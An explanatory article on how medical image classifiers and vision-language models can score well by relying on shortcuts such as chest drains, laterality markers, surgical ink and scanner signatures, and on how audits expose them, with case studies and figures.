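# Auditing medical image models for decisions based on evidence outside the relevant region

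## How a model can be right for reasons outside the relevant region

Medical image models take in a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide and return a finding, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Some draft a whole report. Researchers usually judge these models by how often they are right on images whose correct answer is already recorded, which doesn't show why they are right. A model can score well because it detects the disease, or because it detects something that happened to accompany the disease in the images its developers collected, such as a treatment device or the look of images from one hospital's scanner. An audit is a set of tests meant to distinguish these cases.

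### From labels to answers

The simplest such model is an image classifier, which developers train on a large set of labeled images. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) uses CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. The classifier receives each X-ray as a grid of brightness values and passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, governed by millions of adjustable weights, to produce a score for each disease. During training, an algorithm compares each score with the label, computes an error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough passes over enough images, the scores agree with the labels most of the time.

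The classifier is trained with a one-word label for the whole image, which doesn't specify where the disease is or what it is. The classifier can therefore learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the error.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, describes the usual design. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of features, a small adapter network converts them into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model receives them as extra tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works in, normally a word or part of one.) In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder cuts an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 square patches, which are pooled into 256 image tokens and joined to the tokens of the question (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language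 Models*, 2026). Google's medical version, MedGemma, keeps this design. Its developers added training on medical images with accompanying text, including 231,483 chest X-rays with their reports (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). Not all VLMs still use a separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, one of the models compared in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), feeds the patches straight into the language model.

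In all these designs, image and text tokens pass through the same layers, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the tokens already generated. Unlike a classifier that takes only pixels as input, a VLM also receives the question, which may contain much of the answer.

A vision-language agent is a VLM that works in several steps. In *MIRA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a model that encodes the image once and reasons from that fixed reading. Their agent can zoom, crop or outline a region, mark points, rotate the image, compare lengths and search the web. Each result is added to the model's input before the next step. *CT-Navigator* (2026) applies the idea to CT, moving from the whole scan to single slices and then to regions within them. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes MedRAX, an agent that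 calls separate chest X-ray programs to detect, localise and compare findings. Wang and colleagues warn that indiscriminate tool use can bring in misleading evidence, so an agent has more ways than a classifier to be right or wrong for an odd reason.

### A drain detector with good marks

An invented example shows how far a good score can mislead. A hospital tests a classifier for collapsed lung (pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and 80 of the 100 already had one when they were X-rayed. Of the other 900 patients, 18 (2%) had a drain for some other reason.

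| | Drain on the X-ray | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Now suppose the classifier is a pure drain detector, responding only to the tube. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition that it leaves unflagged, is 882 out of 900, or 98%. Its *AUC* (area under the curve), another common measure, is the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The drain detector has an AUC of 0.89, with ties counted as half, and classifies 962 of the 1,000 patients correctly.

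The 20 patients it misses are the ones with an untreated collapsed lung, the only people in the sample for whom an alarm would have given doctors new information. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, its sensitivity would be zero and its AUC 0.5. Testing it on another thousand X-rays from the same hospital would not reveal this, because the same proportion of patients would have drains and its scores would be the same. Real classifiers don't rely on drains this completely, though Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that theirs performed worse on patients without drains.

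### Shortcut learning

The drain is a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the label in the data at hand but is not a sign of the disease, so it can fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, applying it to failures from across machine learning. In their own toy demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

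Geirhos and colleagues sort the decision rules that fit a model's training data by how well they work on new images. Overfitted rules fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts work on those images but fail on images from a different source. The intended rule works on both. Developers usually test a model on a random, held-out part of their own data, which detects overfitting but not shortcuts. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) stress in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that an overfitted model has absorbed random noise in its training images, whereas a shortcut is a real but superficial regularity.

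*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, however strong the correlation is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by an uneven choice of data. Collecting more images in the same way removes neither kind. Chest drains are an example of the first kind, since doctors everywhere put them into patients with collapsed lungs. A hospital's name stamped on the film is an example of the second, since it becomes predictive only if the developers took most of their sick patients from that hospital.

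Training can settle on the drain even when the collapsed lung is also in the picture, mostly because the drain is easier to learn. According to the survey, training by average error tends to pick up whichever pattern is simpler, and also tends to favour the shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier. A drain is a long tube with sharp edges, while a small collapse may show only as a hairline. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common error function in classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

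### Four sources of a wrong reason

The *relevant region* is the part of an image where clinicians look for the finding, marked by a mask or a box. *Outside evidence* is any image content beyond that region that changes the model's answer. A test of location checks which pixels the answer depends on, for instance by hiding the region and then hiding everything else, or by drawing a heatmap. A heatmap colours each part of the image by its estimated contribution to the output. How much a test of location can reveal depends on where the wrong reason comes from.

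**A local object outside the region.** A test of location works best on objects with a definite place in the image, such as metal markers, rulers and ink on the skin, because covering them changes the model's answer. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in health AI, shows a brain-scan classifier that correctly reported a tumour while an explanation tool traced the decision to the patient's eyeball.

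A model can be right because of a trace spread over the whole image. Hospitals use different scanners and protocols, and Lin and colleagues note that these give images a distinctive style. If one hospital treats more cancer than another, the style predicts cancer. The trace need not be visible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same group in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used cues to sex and race that nobody could see in the MRI scans. If an auditor hides the relevant region and the model still separates the sick from the healthy, something outside that region is carrying information. The reverse test, cropping the image to the relevant region, can falsely reassure the auditor because the scanner's grain and contrast are present there too. Covering one small patch at a time also fails to reveal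 the trace when every other patch still carries it.

**A wrong feature inside the right region.** In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) give the clearest example, again a toy one. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which every numeral had its own colour, then tested it with the colours mixed up. Accuracy was 100% in training and 23% in the test. When the network called a zero a nine because it had the colour of the nines, the heatmap highlighted the digit itself, which was the right place, but did not show that the network had relied on colour. Such a model would pass a test that checks only location. The drain can also be an example, since its tip lies in the space around the lung and a generous box around the lungs will contain much of the tube.

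Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used expert-drawn masks to look for the same gap in medical images. They built two tasks in which the disease was correlated with the imaging site or the view, changed that correlation in the test data, and trained networks with several methods that discourage the use of pixels outside the mask. These methods improved results on the altered test data, but the networks whose heatmaps best matched the masks were not reliably the ones that held up. The researchers concluded that the cause of failure "may not always be spatially defined". In a synthetic version of the experiment, networks trained only on masked images handled the change even though their heatmaps still highlighted the false cue. How well a heatmap matches the mask is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a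 model will hold up when a false cue changes.

A model can also answer correctly from clues in the question's text, though strictly these are not evidence outside the relevant region, since they are not in the image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time questions from six image benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, and described images that did not exist. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat the large multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. That result reflects the question set as much as the models, since a private set with fewer verbal clues might give a much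 lower figure.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training can leave a model answering from the question alone. The difference in training error between the best possible model and the best model that ignores the image equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the question nearly settles the answer, that difference is close to zero, so training does little to make the model use the image. The language part has also already been heavily trained, which favors relying on the text. Across the paper's ten domains, the accuracy gained from having the image ranged from 0.012 to 0.773. If a model relies only on the text, a test of location shows that hiding the relevant region changes nothing, and neither does hiding any other part of the image. A run with no image is needed to show that the text was enough.

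Inside the model, information about one part of an image may also be held at positions that correspond to another part. Many image encoders are vision transformers, which let every patch exchange information with every other. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each patch's internal representation with the network's summary of the whole image. The best-matching patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of photographs, against 68.4% for an older type of network without that exchange. Yet deleting the top-matching half of the patches from the input barely affected accuracy. The most likely explanation is that information about the object had spread into the representations of background patches. An auditor who used those representations to locate the evidence would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the background, which is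 a reason to test the model by changing the pixels themselves. The study used everyday photographs, and *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes the question as underexplored for medical classifiers.

### Where the evidence lies and whether it is legitimate

A model that uses evidence outside the relevant region is not necessarily cheating, though people often treat the two as the same. An experiment can settle whether the model used such evidence, but whether that counts as cheating is a judgement about medicine and the model's job. The coloured digits show that evidence inside the region can be worthless. Useful evidence can also lie outside the region. For example, a large lung collapse can push the windpipe sideways, and a radiologist would be right to take note of it.

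Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and add that in medicine one may want a model to outdo the human rule, so a cue unfamiliar to clinicians is not automatically a bad one. The survey of shortcuts makes a similar point with birds. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the lake in the background is a spurious cue, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the lake is relevant and the body is spurious. Similarly, a program that counts last year's collapsed lungs for the hospital's records could reasonably use a chest drain as a cue, but one that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first could not, even though the pixels, the label and the AUC on the old X-rays might be identical.

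## Documented cases and how each came to light

Nearly all the documented cases come from research models. The main exception is a skin-cancer classifier that was already on the European market when dermatologists found that ink and scale bars could cause false positives. Adding one object to an otherwise identical image shows directly whether that object changes the model's answer. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy at a new hospital, which can have many causes. A COVID-19 study used both tests, and two others, on the same models.

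### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high scores. X-rays of patients with the new disease were scarce, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the two collections also separates sick patients from healthy ones. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets".

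The researchers trained their own models in the same way as the published ones. Their first data set took its positive cases from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and its negative cases from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. The second, meant to be cleaner, used positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, drawn from two collections published by the same research team.

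Models trained on the first data set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from that data set and 0.76 on the Spanish ones, a loss of about half their advantage over chance. When models were trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first data set, the AUC fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, so drawing all the Spanish images from one region had not solved the problem. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital, and the positives came from several hospitals in a different period.

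The drop might have had a cause other than shortcuts, such as an overly complex network or a change in the task. X-rays printed in journals tend to show the disease plainly, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and his co-authors therefore trained simpler networks and, separately, relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The drop remained both times, which made shortcuts the best explanation, though these tests did not identify them.

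To identify the shortcuts, the researchers drew heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients, which gradually blends a reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel along the way. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small letters that label the patient's left or right side. An earlier study of pneumonia at three hospitals had also implicated text on the film. Other highlighted areas were arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the most intense highlighting was in the bottom corners.

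Because a heatmap shows only location, the researchers next trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. To discourage needless changes, training penalized the networks if converting an image and then converting it back did not recover the original. The edits changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the edited images the opposite label. This confirmed that they relied on at least one of the altered features, but it did not show which, because each edit could change lungs, markers and borders together.

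In the last test, the researchers swapped only the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from roughly one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive X-ray fell, but only to almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's estimate as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's estimate more. The marker's effect was therefore not just a result of pasting in a patch.

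They ran a similar test on posture. In the positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the image. Moving a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 several hundred times. This was again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced, although the model's estimated probability stayed below 1%. These swaps are the study's most direct evidence, but they involve individual images and don't show how much of the overall AUC depended on markers or shoulders.

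The study also found that some cues carry over to new hospitals, which complicates an audit. The difference in patient positioning existed in both data sets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, also kept working on external images. A COVID-19 model could use such cues and keep part of its score at a new hospital, so even the remaining AUC of 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much.

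By the time DeGrave and colleagues published the journal version in 2021, at least one of the criticised models, COVID-Net, had reportedly reached several hospitals. According to Imaging Technology News, it was unclear whether anyone used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on PCR tests.

A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, checked the data instead of the models. It used networks that the researchers had certified as detectors of one property each, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell positive from negative X-rays, a model could use that property as a shortcut. COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, had both the sharpness and the contrast shortcut, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.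 DeGrave's Spanish positives came from one of those three. The two results are compatible because DeGrave's team had combined those positives with negatives from another collection, and had found cues other than sharpness and contrast.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In the test set of ChestX-ray14, the American collection from which DeGrave took his negatives, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, the same proportion as in the invented example described earlier. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined an existing network that was trained on this collection and reproduced a well-known research model.

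A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes found that a large share of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and the team computed the AUC for each group, which was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 had masked the network's weakness on untreated cases, which can be fatal, whereas treated cases are usually benign.

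The researchers call this procedure error auditing. It doesn't require a list of suspected subgroups in advance, but someone has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to notice. They therefore also tried an automatic search, which sorted the collapsed-lung cases into clusters by the network's internal features. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. A reviewer comparing the two would probably have spotted the drains. But on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same search failed to separate the subgroups the team already knew about.

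*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such a search can fail. Training tends to make a network discard variation that doesn't help with its task, so images that differ only in how the hospital acquired them may not form a separate cluster. The paper also points out that splitting results by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, doesn't help when the attribute that matters is missing from the clinical records.

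Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues later tested whether the drain result held for X-rays from a different hospital, using the CheXpert collection. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging learned to recognise drains and labelled them in CheXpert images. The researchers trained new networks on CheXpert and tested them on 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 without, varying only how many of the collapsed-lung X-rays showed a drain. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all of them did and 0.77 when none did. On ChestX-ray14, which was not used for training, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised the scores but barely narrowed the gap.

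Neither team erased a drain from an X-ray to see whether the model's answer changed. Patients with drains may have had larger lung collapses to begin with, which even a model that ignored the drain would detect more easily. However, a working drain lets the lung expand again, which should make the collapse harder to see. The models' reliance on drains is the most likely explanation, but these experiments can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

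All these were research models. The collapsed-lung case has since become something of a standard exercise. For example, one project in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents that build models for clinicians, is a "debiased" collapsed-lung classifier trained on ChestX-ray14.

### Skin cancer: ink, scale bars and dark corners

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. The ink can therefore appear with melanoma in training images, even though it shows only that a doctor was suspicious. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how ink affected a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Ink reduced the classifier's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means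 it flagged more than half of the harmless moles. Cropping the images to remove the ink restored the specificity.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture. They tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. The team digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, leaving the lesions unchanged. Two of the bars did not significantly reduce specificity. The other four reduced it from 87.9% to between 43.9% and zero, and at zero the classifier calls every harmless mole a melanoma. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

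The same group also tested the dark corners that a dermatoscope's round tube leaves in a photograph. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large dark corners to images of 233 lesions. Only the large ones had a clear effect, lowering specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%. They raised the classifier's scores, which pushed more harmless lesions over the fixed threshold of 0.5, but did not change the order of the scores much. The AUC therefore stayed at 0.96, and an audit that reported only AUC would have missed the drop in specificity.

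All three experiments changed the picture while the true diagnosis stayed the same, so they show cause and effect more clearly than the comparison of drained and undrained patients. The errors were mostly false alarms, which lead to unnecessary worry and surgery but are less dangerous than missed melanomas. The product was already on sale, and users had to learn from outside researchers which accessories to keep out of the frame.

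In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from skin images with the lesion hidden. They blacked out the lesions in two widely used research collections, and also covered each lesion with a rectangle to hide its shape. Networks trained and tested on the rest of the image still distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions much better than chance. This shows that the background contains usable clues, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on complete images relies on them, because that network can also use the lesion. Other researchers have run the same kind of test on chest X-rays by masking the lungs.

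### Hip fractures and beer

Sometimes the cue is a patient trait or part of the hospital's routine, so there is no object in the image to cover. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, also from 2019. Their research networks could predict fracture from hip X-rays, but also 5 patient traits and 14 features of the hospital process, including the scanner model and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The networks predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for fracture.

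The researchers then matched test patients with and without fractures on the recorded variables. The AUC for fracture fell to 0.67 when they matched on patient traits, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on hospital variables. A heatmap could not have shown this drop. The method works only if the relevant variables were recorded, and the matched test sets are smaller and less typical than the original.

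Hill, Koback and Schilling chose a deliberately implausible task for *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024). They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks had picked up confounding variables that correlated with diet, such as who the patient was and where the X-ray had been taken.

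The researchers built these models only as a demonstration. If a network can predict from a knee image whether a patient drinks beer, a respectable AUC is weak evidence that such an image shows a new disease marker.

### Labels on bones, callipers on babies

Radiographers label bone X-rays with the side of the body and sometimes their own initials. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study by Paul Yi and collaborators, who trained research networks on 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands to separate normal from abnormal ones. A radiologist inspected 500 heatmaps and found that the networks emphasised the labels in 89% of them. A network trained on the labels alone reached an AUC of 0.638, so the labels carried some information about the diagnosis.

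The labels were evidently not needed for good performance, although the 89% by itself suggests that the model depended on them almost entirely. When the researchers covered the labels and trained again, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857, and 91% of the heatmaps now emphasised features such as bones.

When sonographers find a good ultrasound view of a fetus, they freeze the picture, add text and place callipers to measure the head, abdomen or thigh bone. These marks can lie on top of the anatomy. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained a network on such pictures to identify the view. It was right 97.0% of the time on marked images and 85.6% on unmarked ones from the same screening programme.

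Part of the drop in accuracy on unmarked images was due to their lower quality, since sonographers tend to put callipers on the best images. To separate this effect from that of the marks, the researchers erased the marks from the training images, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and retrained the network. Accuracy on unmarked images rose to about 94%, so most of the drop was due to the marks. Retraining did not help on images from another country, which also had no marks. The original network scored 80.5% on them, and the retrained one did about the same.

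Lin and colleagues found that networks that outline organs relied on the same cue as those that name the view. They took 110 recordings of real examinations in which the sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks. The anatomy in the picture stayed the same, but the network's outlines changed when the marks appeared. The researchers compared the outlines before and after using the Dice score, a measure of overlap that is 100% for identical shapes. The score was 82% for the cervix and 89% for the fetal head. For a network trained on images without marks, the scores were 97% and 98%.

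The frozen picture allows an unusually clean experiment because callipers are added to it in ordinary clinical work, so no one has to alter the image specially for the test. The failure would matter in a tool meant to guide the sonographer during the scan, which has to work before the callipers are there. Both ultrasound projects used research models, and both teams could correct the problem by retraining.

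The same paper describes a shortcut that nobody put into the images. Photographs of skin lesions usually have the lesion in the middle. Many networks add a border of zeros around the picture, which lets them detect how close a pixel is to the edge. The researchers' network had learned to treat pixels near the edge as healthy skin, and it failed to outline lesions there. Training on randomly cropped photographs, in which lesions could be anywhere, removed the fault.

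### Models that recognise the machine

The newest cases come from photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue give off sound waves that a detector turns into a picture. The technique is young and its data sets are small. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four machines of the same commercial model and found that each left its own traces, from broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy. The group had presented *Hardware-related biases in machine learning algorithms for photoacoustic image analysis* at a conference in 2024.

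The main experiments used calf images from two of the machines, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. The researchers corrected the visible traces as well as they could, then trained a network to identify which machine had made each image. It did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. A trace like this, called a *site signature*, remains after cropping. Given only a patch 3 millimetres square, the network still reached an AUC of 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

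A network's ability to recognise the imaging machine does harm only if the machine also predicts the diagnosis. The researchers controlled how strongly the machine was associated with disease in the training data, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 (or −1) means that one machine imaged all the patients and the other all the healthy volunteers. Networks trained at 0 performed consistently on every test set. Those trained at −0.5 did well only on test sets with the same association, and got worse as the association weakened or reversed. With equal groups, an association of that strength means that three quarters of the people imaged on one machine have the disease, compared with a quarter on the other, which could easily happen when two clinics pool their data. Bias was measurable at half that strength, and at 1 or −1 the predictions depended entirely on the machine.

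Heatmaps also showed this. As the association grew, the highlighted areas moved from the middle of the calf to noise deep in the tissue, and then to pixels above the skin, outside the body. The team could interpret the shift because it had an unbiased network for comparison, which an auditor who receives one finished model won't have. The team cautions that its two machines were different versions of the same model, so some of the effect may come from the version rather than the individual device.

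These were research models, and the team had introduced the bias deliberately, so the study shows a problem that could arise in a future multi-hospital trial rather than one that has occurred in a clinic. The shortcut was easy to learn because the machine could be recognized perfectly, while the disease could be detected with an AUC of only about 0.77.

The same group had earlier found a shortcut based on patients' sex. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, showed that a network could recognise a person's sex from photoacoustic calf images with an AUC of 0.75, almost as well as another network recognised the artery disease. When all the diseased people in the training data were men, the disease network's AUC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same sex imbalance. Each training set had only 48 people and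 the margins of error were wide, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### The cases side by side

The figures below are not comparable across rows, since the teams measured different things.

| Task and study | Cue | Size of the effect | What exposed it | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Laterality markers, patient position, image edges | AUC 0.992 on familiar data, 0.76 on external data | External test, heatmaps, generative edits, marker swaps | Research copies of published models; COVID-Net had reached hospitals, clinical use unclear |
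| Collapsed lung (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Chest drain | AUC 0.94 with drain, 0.77 without | Radiologist's review of errors | Research |
| Collapsed lung, repeated (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | Chest drain | AUC 0.85 with drain, 0.77 without | Test sets with different shares of drains | Research |
| Melanoma (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) | Surgical ink | Specificity 84.1% without ink, 45.8% with it | Comparison of marked and unmarked images | On the market |
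| Melanoma (Winkler and colleagues, 2021) | Scale bars | Specificity 87.9% without bars, 0–43.9% with four of the six | Bars added digitally | On the market |
| Melanoma (Sies and colleagues) | Large dark corners | Specificity 96.5% without, 87.9% with | Corners added digitally | On the market |
| Melanoma (Bissoto and colleagues) | Image content other than the lesion | Well above chance with no lesion visible | Training and testing with the lesion hidden | Research |
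| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | Patient traits and hospital process | AUC 0.78, falling to 0.52 after balancing | Balanced test sets | Research |
| Avoiding beer, from knee X-rays (Hill and colleagues) | Confounding variables | AUC 0.73 | A target with no plausible sign in the image | Demonstration only |
| Abnormal arm X-rays (Yi and collaborators, in Physics World) | Radiographers' labels | AUC 0.638 from labels alone; no loss when covered | Heatmaps, training on labels alone | Research |
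| Naming fetal ultrasound views (Mikolaj and colleagues) | Callipers and text | Accuracy 97.0% with marks, 85.6% without | Test on unmarked images, retraining | Research |
| Outlining organs in ultrasound (Lin and colleagues) | Callipers and text | Overlap of 82–95% between outlines of the same frozen image | Recordings before and after marking | Research |
| Artery disease, photoacoustic (Bender and colleagues) | Individual machine | Complete reliance at the strongest association | Controlled mix of machine and disease | Research |
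| Artery disease, photoacoustic (Knopp and colleagues) | Patient's sex | AUC up to 0.21 lower on balanced data | Controlled mix of sex and disease | Research |

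## Before testing: the region, the pass mark and the baselines

Before hiding or editing any part of an image, an auditor has to decide where the evidence should be and what result would count as a failure. It also helps to run some simple tests that need no image editing, to see how much of a model's score could come from the patients' records, one suspected cue or the wording of the question.

### Drawing the relevant region

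Clinicians mark the most trustworthy regions. In MS-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays, radiologists drew boxes around findings described in the written reports. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 452 of its cases to audit eight systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Software is a cheaper way to mark regions. CLEAR, a method presented in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), uses a grounding model, a program that looks for the part of an image a phrase refers to. The program can miss part of a finding or mark the wrong place, so CLEAR's developers treat its box as a place to test, not as proof of where the evidence lies. If the program finds nothing, the whole image becomes the region, and the test gives no information about location.

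A box is quick to draw but also includes whatever lies next to the finding, such as part of a chest drain. A mask that follows the finding's outline includes less of the surroundings, but its shape can reveal the diagnosis, so Bissoto and colleagues also covered skin lesions with plain rectangles. Covering one box may not hide the whole finding. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had drawn several boxes for the same finding, and Lotfinia and colleagues covered only one at a time, so a model that still reported the finding may have been using another box.

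If the margin around the region is too tight, the edge of the lesion stays visible, and if it is too wide, the region includes the objects the auditor is worried about. One solution is to try several margins and report them all, as *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) did with photographs of the retina. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors mainly look for it at the optic disc, the round spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used a separate network to find the disc and discarded the 1.8% of photographs in which it failed. They then blacked out a circle centred on the disc, with a diameter between 10% and 60% of the image's width, and trained new networks for each size. For each size, they used the same circle in every photograph instead of fitting it to the disc, because disc size might itself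 bias the diagnosis.

The AUC was 0.94 with the whole photograph, 0.88 with a 30% circle hiding the disc, and still 0.87 with a 60% circle. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the same 60% circle lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80. The researchers attribute the remaining performance to glaucoma also thinning the layer of nerve fibres spread across the retina. Clinicians can see this thinning in photographs only after about half of the layer has gone, but a network might detect it earlier. Heatmaps averaged over the test images highlighted the areas where the layer is thickest. If the researchers are right, an audit that treated everything outside the disc as a shortcut would have failed a model for detecting real disease.

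Chest X-rays raise the same problem. A standard lung mask leaves out the heart, which seems reasonable when the finding is a collapsed lung. But an enlarged heart is itself a finding, and it also supports a diagnosis of fluid in the lungs, since heart failure often causes both. Part of the lung lies behind the heart on a frontal X-ray, so the mask may also cut off some pneumonias. The auditor and clinicians therefore need to agree, for each finding, on a list of what outside the region may legitimately affect the model's answer. They should do this before anyone sees the results, because people can find a medical excuse for almost any bright spot on a heatmap.

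### The claim, the pass mark and the number of cases

One testable claim is that swapping the side marker on an X-ray changes the model's answer about collapsed lung in fewer than 1% of this hospital's emergency patients. This claim specifies the finding, the patients, the suspected cue and the failure rate the hospital will accept. "The model uses the image properly" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these.

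Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for sorting systems into those that use the image and those that don't before they ran the decisive test. On questions that need the image, they compared each system with MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that receives only the question. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a constant answer scores 50%. Qwen3-VL-32B was 7.7 points better than the text-only model, and MedGemma 1.5 was 4.6 points better. Both differences were statistically significant but within the 10-point margin the researchers used to call two systems equivalent. The two models would therefore pass a test of whether the image helped at all, but fail one that required an advantage of more than 10 points.

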